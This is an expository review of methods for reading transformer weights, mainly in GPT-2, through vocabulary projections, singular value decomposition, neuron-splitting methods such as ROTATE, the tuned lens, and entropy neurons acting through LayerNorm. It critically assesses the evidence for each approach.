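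For heads in higher layers, the list depends on how much of each token's embedding remains in the stream. The surname head, in layer 22, pairs complete English surnames with endings from elsewhere, such as "opoulos" and "ovich". Dar and colleagues say that names and parts of names seem to attend to each other. These pairs don't combine into real surnames, so the head isn't assembling names. It could be tracking where people appear in the text.

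Taking the 50 largest entries from the whole table can also mislead. A head compares the available earlier tokens separately for each current token, so adding the same amount to all of one current token's scores would leave its attention unchanged but move its pairs up the list. Elhage and colleagues warn that query-key weights are not comparable between different query vectors and say there is no clearly right way to normalise them. In the law head's list, "legal" comes first in a large share of the pairs. This could mean that the head specialises in law, or only that "legal" has high scores with many tokens. Ranking the possible partners for one current token at a time would avoid this problem.

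### Neurons at every depth

Dar and colleagues printed key and value lists for 15 neurons in GPT-2 medium, including the months neuron. The themes appear from the first layer to the last. One first-layer neuron's tokens include "Television", "Hulu", "broadcasters" and "#netflix".

The neuron with index 29 in layer 19 is about thought. Its lists contain "subconscious", "memories", "brainstorm", "imagination", "amygdala", "flashbacks" and "OCD". The words differ in grammar and register, and some are clinical while others are everyday words, so their meaning is what unites them. Neuron 166 in layer 23, the last layer, is the opposite case:

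> #k, #ks, #kish, #kus, #kowski, #king, #kHz, #KING, #krit

These tokens all begin with k and continue a word or number without a space, but they have nothing else in common. A neuron that promotes continuations with the right next letter would be useful in the last layer, where the model is about to output a token.

Some lists make sense only once the reader supplies a missing word. In layer 3, the lists of neuron 2711 contain "purposes", "sake", "reasons", "convenience", "ages", "awhile", "beginners" and "foreseeable". All of these can come soon after "for", but they share no topic, so a reader looking for one might call the lists noise. The lists also contain "Metatron", "Brewers" and "#printf", which don't fit as well. If the interpretation is right, the neuron encodes which words can fill a position in a phrase.

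A few of the attention heads that Dar and colleagues printed are much harder to read. Among the query-key pairs for layer 12, head 9, are these:

> PST, usual; etimes, foreseeable; Flynn, Logged; ours, modern; veto, precedent; listed, breastfeeding

The full list has several words to do with time, including "future", "tomorrow", "yearly" and "weekends", but calling this a time head wouldn't account for "veto, recourse" or "any, anybody". The value-output list for layer 12, head 14, mixes clear pairs, such as "died, perished" and "testify, testifying", with less clear ones, such as "shed, skelet" and "chart, EY". Such cases are compatible with direct reading, which requires only that many weights are readable, not all of them. But a reader who can find a theme in most lists, and who discounts whatever doesn't fit, will tend to overestimate how many weights are readable.

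### Do keys and values match?

Counting tokens shared between lists doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. Dar and colleagues reasoned that a neuron's key and value should have related lists, since the key determines how much of the value the neuron adds. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

> Sim_k(*x*, *y*) = |top-k(*x*) ∩ top-k(*y*)| / |top-k(*x*) ∪ top-k(*y*)|

This score is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one. It is 0 for lists with no tokens in common and 1 for lists with the same tokens. With k = 100, two lists that share 15 tokens score 15/185, or about 0.08. Two lists drawn independently and uniformly from the whole vocabulary would share only 0.2 tokens on average.

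Dar and colleagues compared matched keys and values with keys and values shuffled within the same layer. The top-ranked tokens of the matched pairs overlapped more. The same was true of matching value and output subheads of attention heads, and of matching query and key subheads. Shuffling within a layer is a sensible control because if a few odd tokens ranked high for nearly every vector in a layer, they would raise the overlap of the shuffled pairs too.

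It is less clear what the result shows about readability. If a neuron's key and value point in similar directions in the residual stream, they will have similar lists under any fixed projection, even one that uses meaningless labels instead of words. A higher overlap shows that the two vectors are related and that the projection preserves the relation. A person still has to judge whether the shared tokens mean anything.

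GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 layers, so the 5% whose key and value lists overlap by at least 15% come to about 4,900. This 5% is not a measure of how many neurons are readable, because a neuron that responded to "Saudi" and promoted "Arabia" could have two clear lists with no overlap. If keys detect patterns and values represent what follows, as *Key-Value Memories* conjectures, many good neurons should look like this. High overlap picks out neurons that promote the same kind of token they respond to, such as the months neuron. The figure therefore doesn't show that the other 95% are unreadable, though it also gives no evidence that they can be read.

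### Active weights and the hidden state

Dar and colleagues also checked whether the lists of active weights resemble the tokens in the stream. They ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews from IMDB, a collection of 50,000, and recorded the hidden state *h* for every token at the end of each layer. Then they picked the *m* most active weight vectors in that layer and asked how many of the hidden state's top tokens appeared in at least one of their lists:

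> R_k(*x*₁, …, *x*ₘ, *h*) = |top-k(*h*) ∩ (top-k(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ top-k(*x*ₘ))| / k

Here, all the vectors are already in embedding space. If the hidden state's top 100 tokens include 30 that appear in the active weights' lists, the score is 0.3. A neuron's activity is the output of the function *f*, and an attention subhead's activity is the coefficient by which the head multiplies the output vector. Dar and colleagues calculated separate scores for feed-forward keys, feed-forward values, value subheads and output subheads.

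For comparison, they replaced the hidden state with one chosen at random from those they had recorded. The active weights' lists covered the correct hidden state better than the random one. In a variant of the test, they used the hidden state at the end of the last layer, which produces the prediction, and the lists again covered the correct one better. They concluded that the active weights mirror the hidden state "at least to some extent".

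Some of this agreement follows from how the model works. The layer adds its active values to the stream, which should raise the scores of their top tokens there. A key is active because its dot product with the incoming stream is large, so the two are likely to share tokens. If the random hidden states came from different layers, the agreement could also have another explanation, since states from the same layer may resemble one another whatever the text is about.

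The last-layer variant is more informative for weights low in the model. Later layers could have erased or transformed an early neuron's contribution before it reached the final state, but some connection between the neuron's token list and the prediction apparently survives. The test shows only that the two are correlated. One would have to change the weight to find out whether it causes the prediction.

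### Looking up weights by topic

If token lists describe weights, one should be able to start with a topic and find the weights that deal with it. Dar and colleagues did this by choosing a few seed words, averaging their embeddings and ranking every feed-forward value by its dot product with the average. Before averaging, they subtracted the mean embedding of the whole vocabulary, μ, which they say makes the results more readable. For the seeds "cm", "kg" and "inches", the score of a value vector *v* is

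> *v*·[(e_cm + e_kg + e_inches)/3 − μ]

where e stands for a token's embedding. The search covers about 98,000 values.

The highest-ranked value was number 2917 in layer 20. Its list includes "inches" and "kg", along with "pounds", "ounces", "kilometres", "hours", "weeks", "acres" and "%". This group is broader than the seeds, covering time, area and proportion as well as length and weight. One might call this a neuron for units, or for words that come after a number. Both descriptions fit the list, but they would lead to different predictions about when the neuron fires.

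Two other searches gave similar results. Starting from the seeds "horse", "dog" and "lion", Dar and colleagues found a value in layer 21 whose decoded tokens include "wildlife", "predators", "veterinary", "livestock" and "hunters". The seeds "python", "java" and "javascript" led to a value in layer 14 whose tokens include "filesystem", "debugging", "kernel", "Apache" and "Mozilla". The programming list is a good sign because "python" can also mean a snake and "java" can mean coffee, but the list has no words related to either.

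A lookup will always return values that score well on the seeds, so finding "kg" in the first list proves nothing. The words that were not seeds are better evidence, although words close to the seeds in the embedding table would also score well. The animal value also ranked second for its seeds and the programming value third, so these examples were not simply the top results. The method still narrows tens of thousands of neurons to a short list of candidates, which is useful even if some of them turn out to do something else.

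## The view that weights must be recombined before they can be read

When Geva and colleagues had people read token lists from GPT-2 base, 63% of the top tokens fitted no pattern. One explanation is that a neuron has several functions. If its value vector is the sum of a direction for months and a direction for weapons, its list will contain tokens for both, along with tokens only loosely related to either. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. On this view, the readable units are other directions in the same weights, and one has to find them before projecting onto the vocabulary.

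### Why a head's columns are arbitrary

The argument is strongest for attention heads, because one can split the same head into subheads in different ways, as the four-word model showed. In GPT-2, for any invertible 64-by-64 matrix A,

> W_VO = W_V W_O = (W_V A)(A⁻¹ W_O)

Replacing W_V with W_V A and W_O with A⁻¹ W_O (and adjusting the value bias to match) changes the token lists but not what the head does. The query and key weights can also be recombined without changing what the head does. So an unreadable token list for a subhead doesn't show that the head is unreadable.

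Singular value decomposition (SVD) avoids this because it starts from the product. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple steps, each of which measures the input along one direction, multiplies by a strength, and writes the result along another direction:

> W_VO = σ₁u₁ᵀv₁ + σ₂u₂ᵀv₂ + … + σ₆₄u₆₄ᵀv₆₄

The *u*'s are the input directions, the *v*'s are the output directions, and the strengths σ, called singular values, are ordered from largest to smallest. The matrix amplifies *u*₁ most, and each later *u* is the direction it amplifies most among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Projecting *v*₁ with E gives the tokens that the head promotes along its strongest direction, and projecting *u*₁ gives the tokens that trigger this promotion.

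Apart from reversing the signs of a *u* and its *v* together, the decomposition is unique if and only if the singular values are all different. The head in the four-word model that swaps animals and government has two singular values of 1, so SVD allows both the clear split and the useless one. If the head wrote twice as strongly for animals, the values would be 2 and 1, and SVD would allow only the clear split.

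A unique direction isn't necessarily meaningful, though. Concepts don't have to be perpendicular to each other, but singular vectors do, so "cat" (1, 0) and "dog" (0.9, 0.1) could never both be input directions of the same head.

Feed-forward neurons don't have this freedom, because of the function *f*. The reason for recombining them is that a model may have more concepts than neurons to store them in. But a singular direction of the key matrix describes what the layer's neurons respond to collectively, and there may be no neuron that fires only for that direction.

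### Singular vectors in GPT-2

Beren Millidge and Sid Black tried this in *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable* (2022), a forum post written at the company Conjecture. After running Dar and colleagues' code, they concluded that the published neurons were cherry-picked and that most neurons looked polysemantic. They then decomposed the W_VO of individual heads in GPT-2 medium and the input and output matrices of its feed-forward layers, which hold the keys and values. They judged about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later layers to be highly readable.

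Many heads had a broad theme, with each singular vector covering part of it. In layer 22, the theme of head 10 was writing and media, and its vectors separated into written things, recordings, journals and newspapers, and social media. Head 3 in that layer had no common theme, but its individual vectors still had clear topics, including cold, rain, the undead and dogs. Head 2 was mostly unreadable apart from some punctuation. The first singular vector of a head was usually uninformative, decoding to a list of very common words.

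Both ends of a direction can be readable. One vector in head 3 had fire words at one end and ice words at the other. Millidge and Black deleted single directions by subtracting σ*u*ᵀ*v* from W_VO, and gave the model a prompt that called for the word "fire". Deleting the fire direction lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting other directions did, and deleting an ice direction raised it. However, they say that deleting one direction rarely changes the model's overall behavior, apparently because many layers do similar work.

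They had no success with query-key matrices. They guess that this is because attention often depends on grammar or position, which wouldn't show up as a topic.

### How the readable directions were counted

Millidge and Black counted readable directions in two ways, both for feed-forward layers only.

| | By hand | With GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 base, medium and large |
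| Matrices | input | input and output |
| Directions per matrix | 40 | 30 |
| Change with depth | almost steady rise | from about 40–50% to 80–90% |
| Change with rank of the direction | first unreadable, middle ones best, then a decline | about 70–80% throughout |

The hand labelling covered 960 directions and took about six hours. A direction counted as readable if roughly 70–80% of its tokens fitted one theme, and was rejected if they clearly mixed several. This is far stricter than Geva and colleagues' rule of four tokens in 30, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

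For the automated count, Millidge and Black used one prompt to have GPT-3 identify what the words in a list had in common, and a second to have it judge whether the answer was right. A direction counted only if both responses were favourable. They warn that GPT-3 tended to invent themes, and that the second prompt corrected this only partly. Some of the worked examples in the prompts are doubtful. One labels a list containing "the", "and", "a" and several punctuation marks as mostly prepositions, though only 5 of its 15 entries are. Another treats "balloons", "feather", "flying", "Wings" and "FAA" as sharing no meaning.

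Readability rises with depth in both counts, but the counts give different results for rank, which Millidge and Black call a major inconsistency. The hand labels are probably more reliable for the first direction, since a list of common words is easy to mistake for a theme. Millidge and Black saw no themes when they looked at random matrices, but they give no count for these from either procedure.

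Several commenters on the post raised objections to the method:

- When two singular values are close, a small amount of noise mixes their vectors, so the individual lists may be unstable. Millidge and Black replied that a head's values are reasonably well spaced.
- SVD can't return more directions than the rank of the matrix. If the model packs in more concepts than that, as Millidge and Black themselves suspect, SVD must miss some. They agreed, but thought a singular vector might capture an average of related concepts.
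- SVD of a simple table of word counts per document also gives readable themes, so a readable direction may reflect little more than which words occur together.

Brown, another commenter, reported that the top singular direction in an image-recognition model was also less readable than the others. Brown said the model's singular directions were sometimes more readable than its neurons, which is a weaker claim than Millidge and Black's.

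### Early layers and late layers

The early layers of GPT-2 base looked much less readable. In *Traveling Words*, Molina (2023) projected both the input and output directions of W_VO for all 12 heads in each of layers 0, 5 and 11. Layer 0 had no readable pattern, and in layer 5 only head 10 was readable, with terms from politics and chemistry. In layer 11, the last, nine heads were readable. Head 3 was about jobs and industries, with pairs such as "Dairy" and "USDA" or "trading" and "Sales". Others dealt with gender, places, names or punctuation.

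This agrees with Millidge and Black about late layers, but the heads they printed came from those layers, which limits how far one can generalise from them. Molina also improved on their procedure by applying LayerNorm's learned parameters to the embeddings before comparing them with the input directions, and by looking at both ends of each pair. Both ends together show an association, while one end alone would show only a topic.

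But early heads can be readable in other ways. Molina also multiplied the embeddings of common nouns by W_QK at layer 0 and looked up the closest tokens. One head returned "space", "lunch" and "mid" for "time", and "under" and "Nether" for "world", so it seems to attend to the first half of a compound word. A related test of W_VO is less informative because Molina added the word's own embedding back before decoding. Most layer-0 heads returned "life" for "life", but the word could rank first even if the head contributed little.

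### Later work with singular vectors

More recently, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) judged singular directions by their effect on a task instead of by their token lists. In *Beyond Components*, they split heads and feed-forward layers into singular directions and tested them on three standard tasks: identifying who receives something, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, and completing a date range with a later year. They argue that a single head can perform several independent computations. According to Paper Notes' *Beyond Components*, a third-party summary, they used GPT-2 small, folded the biases into the matrices, and learned which directions to keep. Their results support splitting heads into directions, but a direction can affect a task without having a readable token list.

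Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, applied SVD to feed-forward layers across the GPT-2 family. They treat each pair of singular vectors as a detector and an effector, and measure each pair's direct contribution to a prediction. They report finding the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary model.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) point out in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* that there has been little justification for assuming that singular vectors coincide with the model's own features. They ask when and why the two should align. According to a summary in Paper Notes, they derived conditions for query-key matrices and looked for signs of alignment in GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of language models.

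In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) question whether to decompose a whole matrix at once. They tested only Google's Gemma-2-2B, not GPT-2. They cut each matrix into blocks of columns, usually 512 wide, and kept the top two singular directions of each block. They measured what share of the matrix's actual output lay along an average direction, compared with a random one. For the feed-forward output matrix in layer 12, the figure was 0.122 for blocks and 0.015 for the whole matrix.

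That comparison favours blocks by construction. With blocks of 512, this matrix yields 36 directions. If all 36 come from the whole matrix, they are perpendicular, so they can't average more than 1/36, or about 0.028. Directions from different blocks can overlap, and must overlap heavily to average 0.122. Manvi and Tajreen don't claim that their directions have readable meanings, so the result isn't evidence against reading whole-matrix singular vectors.

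### More directions than the matrix has dimensions

If concepts outnumber dimensions, one needs a method that can return more directions than SVD. The usual choice is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each of a model's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. These directions describe the activations, though, so one still has to relate them to particular weights.

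Other methods decompose GPT-2's weights more directly. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes each of the 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 small into 6,144 components, eight times the width of the residual stream. Deleting one pair of query and key components substantially suppressed a known attention pattern that helps the model avoid repeating the wrong name. Some mechanisms remained mixed even at this level of detail. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also uses GPT-2 small, but labels its units from the passages that activate them most. One unit in layer 6 that matters for comparing years responds to measures and units of measurement.

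In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) looked for combinations of neurons that fire together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these combinations steered the model's output better than sparse autoencoders did. This fits the view that the useful unit is a combination of neurons, but finding the combinations required running the models on text.

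*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as the directions from sparse autoencoders. This weakens the general case for recombining neurons, but it does less to weaken the case for recombining them before reading tokens, because a neuron can be a good unit for tracing a computation and still have a mixed token list.

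### ROTATE: splitting a single neuron

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) introduce ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weight vector into several readable directions without running the model. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, not on GPT-2, though they say it also applies to feed-forward layers like GPT-2's.

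It looks for directions with high vocabulary kurtosis. If *z* is the list of all token scores for a vector, with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, then

> Kurt(*z*) = average of ((*z*ᵢ − μ)/*s*)⁴ − 3

Normally distributed scores have a kurtosis of 0. If 50 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens scored 1 and all the others 0, it would be about 1,000. Kurtosis doesn't measure whether the tokens are related in meaning, so 50 unrelated tokens would give the same value as 50 tokens for months. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore need evidence that high kurtosis and related meaning go together. They compared random neurons with neurons from the same layers that Hong and colleagues (2025) had identified as encoding a single concept. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than about 90% of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. However, the comparison is somewhat circular, because the concept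 neurons were identified partly by their clear token lists.

To split a weight vector *w*, ROTATE repeats the following steps 50 times:

1. It draws a random vector *h* and reflects *w* across the plane perpendicular to it, which gives *v* = *w* − 2(*w*·*h*)*h*/(*h*·*h*).
2. It projects *v* onto the vocabulary and adjusts *h* by gradient descent to minimise −λ log(1 + Kurt(*z*)) + 1 − cos(*w*, *v*). The first term rewards high kurtosis, the rest penalises turning far from *w*, and λ sets the balance.
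3. It saves *v* as a "vocabulary channel" and masks the tokens whose scores are furthest from the mean, so that the next round has to find something else.

Despite its name, ROTATE uses a single reflection, which isn't strictly a rotation. The reflection can turn *w* into any other vector of the same length, which explains why adding a second one made practically no difference. Only the cosine penalty ties a channel to the neuron. ROTATE also masks known under-trained tokens from the start, because the search otherwise tends to end up at their abnormal embeddings.

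Gemma's neurons, like Llama's, have a second input vector, called a gate, and their activations can be strongly negative. The method finds that neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma promotes words such as "negative" and "positive" when its activation is positive, and "wasn't", "until" and "waiting" when its activation is negative. A single top-token list would mix these functions or leave one out.

### Do the channels describe the neuron?

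To test faithfulness, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each channel of a neuron's gate vector, then write 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more. The table gives the share that passed, with directions from published sparse autoencoders for comparison.

| Method | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
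|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Sparse autoencoder, described in the same way | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Sparse autoencoder, published descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

ROTATE did best in every layer, but more than half of its channels failed in Gemma. The sparse autoencoders were also at a disadvantage, since they were trained on the residual stream and not designed to split a neuron. The descriptions of ROTATE's channels draw on activating texts as well as weights, because the language model saw each channel's top 50 tokens together with the texts that activated it most.

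In a second test, a language model had to pick which of five channel descriptions matched a text. It succeeded 49–60% of the time with ROTATE and 36–49% with sparse autoencoders. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

Deleting channels gave more direct evidence. When Avrahamy and colleagues removed a channel from a gate vector, the neuron's activation fell towards zero on texts that matched the channel and barely changed on others. They matched each text to the channel with the largest dot product, which guarantees some of the fall but not the small effect on other texts. For output vectors, they replaced a token in a prompt with the weight vector and counted the words the model then generated. Deleting a channel cut the share of its own top tokens among those words by 87–90%, while deleting a different channel raised it by 14–24% on average, with wide variation.

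The masking step was essential. Without it, ROTATE kept returning to nearly the same direction over 20 rounds, and the channels accounted for 0.19 of the weight vector's length, compared with 0.78 with masking. Subtracting each channel from the vector, the more usual way to avoid repeats, also worked less well than masking. Runs from different random starting points found similar channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9. The channels are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one run, but they could still reflect structure in the vocabulary that has little to do with the neuron.

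In a check on 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the neuron's own list. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that ROTATE finds tokens that direct reading misses. But the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the 128,000 expected for tokens chosen at random. The neuron's raw projection therefore barely favours most of these tokens, so the evidence that they describe the neuron has to come from the faithfulness and deletion tests.

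Two simpler methods that use only weights did no better than chance on Gemma. One took the neuron's top 50 tokens as the first channel, masked them, took the next 50, and repeated this for later channels. It scored 0.10 for faithfulness and 4% on the matching test. The other applied independent component analysis, a standard technique for separating mixed signals, to the embeddings of the tokens most and least similar to the neuron. It scored 0.25 and 18%. Random scores were 0.17–0.24 and 20%. The first method's low scores don't show that the top 50 tokens were uninformative, because most of its channels came from further down the list, where even an advocate of direct reading wouldn't expect to find much.

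ROTATE searches only for directions that single out a few tokens, so it doesn't help interpret weights whose function has no counterpart in the vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues say two such functions are beyond its scope: regulating the model's confidence and tracking position in the text.

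## The view that much of what weights do is not expressed in tokens

Direct reading and recombination both produce a list of tokens and differ only in which vector they project. Some weights may have no useful list, because the output table may be the wrong one for their layer or their function may be unrelated to favouring particular tokens.

### The output table may misread early layers

Multiplying a vector from layer 3 by E assumes that layer 3 represents "July" along the same direction as the output does. Belrose and colleagues tested this assumption on hidden states in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, and proposed a correction. For each layer they learned a matrix A and a vector *b*, together called a translator, and decoded the hidden state *x* as

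> LayerNorm(*x*A + *b*)E

The logit lens is the same formula without A and *b*. Training adjusted each translator to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output, and left E unchanged.

The vector *b* corrects for what later layers add on average. The logit lens ignores this average, but a model may rely on it as a constant. The matrix A corrects for changes in the directions between layers. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, Belrose and colleagues compared how the coordinates of the hidden states vary together at each layer. Two coordinates with very large variance, which first appeared at layer 4, dominated the comparison. Without them, the layers still became gradually less similar with depth.

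How well the logit lens works depends on the model. On a sample passage, it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. Belrose and colleagues say the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, although the tuned lens improved the decoded predictions there too.

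The drift also seems to be gradual. A translator trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, and deleting any single layer except the first barely affected Pythia 6.9B's predictions. So the problem mainly affects early layers, where Molina found few readable heads in GPT-2 base.

If drift explained those unreadable heads, translating early weights before projecting them should help. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 125M. They scored each token list by how similar its tokens were in a separate table of word embeddings, and compared real weights with shuffled ones. Translation widened the gap between real and shuffled weights from 0.018 to 0.030 for feed-forward keys, but narrowed it slightly for feed-forward values, from 0.011 to 0.010. They describe the improvement as consistent, but the gap widened for only five of the eight kinds of vector in their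 results. Four of those five are singular vectors of W_VO and W_QK. The real scores for W_VO match those for W_QK to four decimals, both with and without translation, which looks like an error. In larger models, projection seemed to do poorly with or without translation.

The translation is also questionable for reading weights. If the stream becomes *x*A, a key must become *k*(A⁻¹)ᵀ to keep the same dot product with it, but Belrose and colleagues applied the same translator to keys and values. Their results are good evidence that hidden states drift, but give little reason to think drift explains most unreadable weights.

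### Neurons that set the model's confidence

Drift between layers can't explain an unreadable neuron in the last layer, where only LayerNorm comes between the neuron's output and E. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) searched the last layer of GPT-2 base for neurons with large value vectors whose projected scores hardly differ from token to token. Such a neuron should have almost no effect, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but training penalises large weights, so a large value vector probably has a use. They studied six of these neurons, called entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens.

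The 768 singular values of E drop close to zero around the 755th, so a vector along the last dozen or so singular directions directly changes the logits very little. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively along these directions. Their output increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm divides the whole stream by a larger standard deviation. This shrinks everything else in the stream, and therefore the logits.

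Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If an entropy neuron doubles the standard deviation, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The ranking is the same, but the model is less confident.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's loss changed (the loss is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability). They then repeated the measurement with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for the entropy neurons in GPT-2 base, LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the effect. The mechanism is clearer in GPT-2 than in Pythia and Gemma, where the figure was only 30–40%.

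One of the six, neuron 2378 in layer 11, lowers GPT-2's confidence in its predictions, which reduces the loss when the model is wrong and slightly raises it when the model is right. In one text, GPT-2 wrongly gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss. The neuron is also active when a passage repeats, and repetition usually makes GPT-2 very confident. Stolfo and colleagues duplicated passages of 100 tokens and, during the second copy, capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first. This reduced entropy by up to 70%, and by up to 20% on naturally occurring repeats.

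A list of this neuron's top tokens would look like any other, because ranking the tokens discards the size of their scores. The full set of scores is more helpful. Stolfo and colleagues found the entropy neurons partly by projecting value vectors onto the vocabulary and looking for scores that varied little. Projection can therefore help identify such a neuron, even though its top tokens don't explain what it does. Explaining it also requires accounting for the change in magnitude that Dar and colleagues ignored when they left out LayerNorm.

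Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. They found some in GPT-2 base, though these shifted the output less than the entropy neurons did. Token frequency neurons act through token scores, but a short list of their top tokens could still mislead. One in Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. A reader would probably dismiss its list of unrelated rare words as noise, when the neuron is making a small adjustment to the whole vocabulary.

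### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons act through LayerNorm's divisor, fixing the divisor should disable them. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the divisor with a constant in one part of GPT-2 at a time, fine-tuning the model after each replacement. The entropy neurons were inactive in the resulting models, as Stolfo and colleagues' account predicts.

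But the models still worked well. GPT-2 medium had a loss of 2.764 on held-out text, compared with 2.739 for a copy fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact. More fine-tuning didn't close the gap. Varying the divisor thus seems to matter little on average, at least once the other weights have adjusted. But an average can hide rare, serious mistakes, which neuron 2378 seems to help prevent.

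LayerNorm also affects components that do favour particular tokens. Baroni and colleagues estimated each attention head's effect on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 base by projecting the head's output with LayerNorm's divisor held fixed. They compared this estimate with the change in the logit when they removed the output just before the final LayerNorm. The average error was 49% of the average true effect. Removing a head's output changes the divisor, which rescales everything else in the stream, and the projection does not account for this. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero.

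### Position and the first token

If *e* is a token's embedding and *p* its position vector, a first-layer head's score for positions *i* and *j* is, LayerNorm and biases aside, a sum of four terms:

> (e_i + p_i)W_QK(e_j + p_j)ᵀ = e_iW_QKe_jᵀ + e_iW_QKp_jᵀ + p_iW_QKe_jᵀ + p_iW_QKp_jᵀ

Projecting W_QK with E shows only the term of the attention score that involves two token embeddings. If a head always attends to the previous token, its scores come mostly from the term with two position vectors, and its list of token pairs shows only any token preferences it also has. One could instead multiply W_QK by the table of position vectors to see which positions attend to which, but this would make the matrix readable in terms of positions, not tokens.

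Attention to the first token is a less obvious case. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to attend somewhere. Heads often put all their attention on the first token, where they pick up little to write. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) presents evidence from a version of GPT-2 medium that individual neurons control this. The search for them used the score

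> (*v*W_Q)·*k*₁

where *v* is the neuron's value vector scaled to length 1, W_Q is the query matrix of a later head, and *k*₁ is that head's key vector for the first token. A high score means that the neuron pushes the head's query towards the first token.

The researchers then deleted a neuron's contribution from the input of one head, at the current position only, and measured what changed. In their main example, a higher neuron activation increased the head's attention to the first token and made the head's output smaller, in effect turning the head off. The neuron's token list would show what its value vector does if it goes straight to the output table, but this effect goes through the head's query matrix. The score finds the effect using weights and one key vector, without the vocabulary.

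Entropy neurons depend on similar internal signals. Stolfo and colleagues turned off three induction heads in GPT-2 base by forcing them to attend to the first token. Neuron 2378's activation on repeated text then fell close to its level on text that didn't repeat. The neuron therefore seems to respond to a signal that text is repeating, whatever the words are. Stolfo and colleagues also cite earlier work by Nicola Cancedda that linked the directions E maps close to zero with attention to the first token. Those directions may be useful for carrying such signals because writing to them hardly changes the prediction.

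### How much of a model's state can be put into words

These cases show that some functions have no natural token list, but not how common such functions are. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports a related measurement of activations in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its "Jacobian lens" measures how a small change to the stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Combining this average with the output table gives one direction per token for each layer.

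The researchers approximated activations as positive combinations of a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25, but this never captured more than 10% of the variance in the activations. They also split vectors that represent particular concepts into a part made of token directions and a remainder. The token part contained a median of only 6–7% of the variance, but it had most of the influence on what the model reported. When they asked the model to think of, say, a sport, swapping the token part for that of another sport put the new sport among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

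The 10% figure partly reflects the limit on the number of directions. With no limit, and with negative weights allowed, the token directions could span the entire stream. The directions also cover only concepts that a single token can express. Still, the model clearly used some information that the lens didn't show. When a passage called for an adjective next, the model predicted one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question was about the part of speech.

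One finding about weights supports reading them directly. The token directions interacted with the model's weights more broadly than other directions did, which suggests that many components read from them or write to them. However, these are corrected directions, which agree closely with the logit lens only in the last several layers, and in roughly the first third of the model even the corrected readings were mostly noise.

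### What direct readers concede

Dar and colleagues allow for much of this, so an entropy neuron doesn't refute their view. They write that their evidence for the vocabulary view "does not preclude other factors from being involved", and they claim in their abstract only that one can understand these models in embedding space "at least in part".

If E has full rank, a vector's 50,257 scores determine it exactly, so in principle they contain everything about an entropy neuron's value vector, including the part along directions that E maps close to zero. But that part barely changes the scores, and a list of the top 50 tokens loses it. Defenders of decoding therefore have to concede that the short lists leave out some of what weights do, as well as that some factors lie outside the vocabulary.

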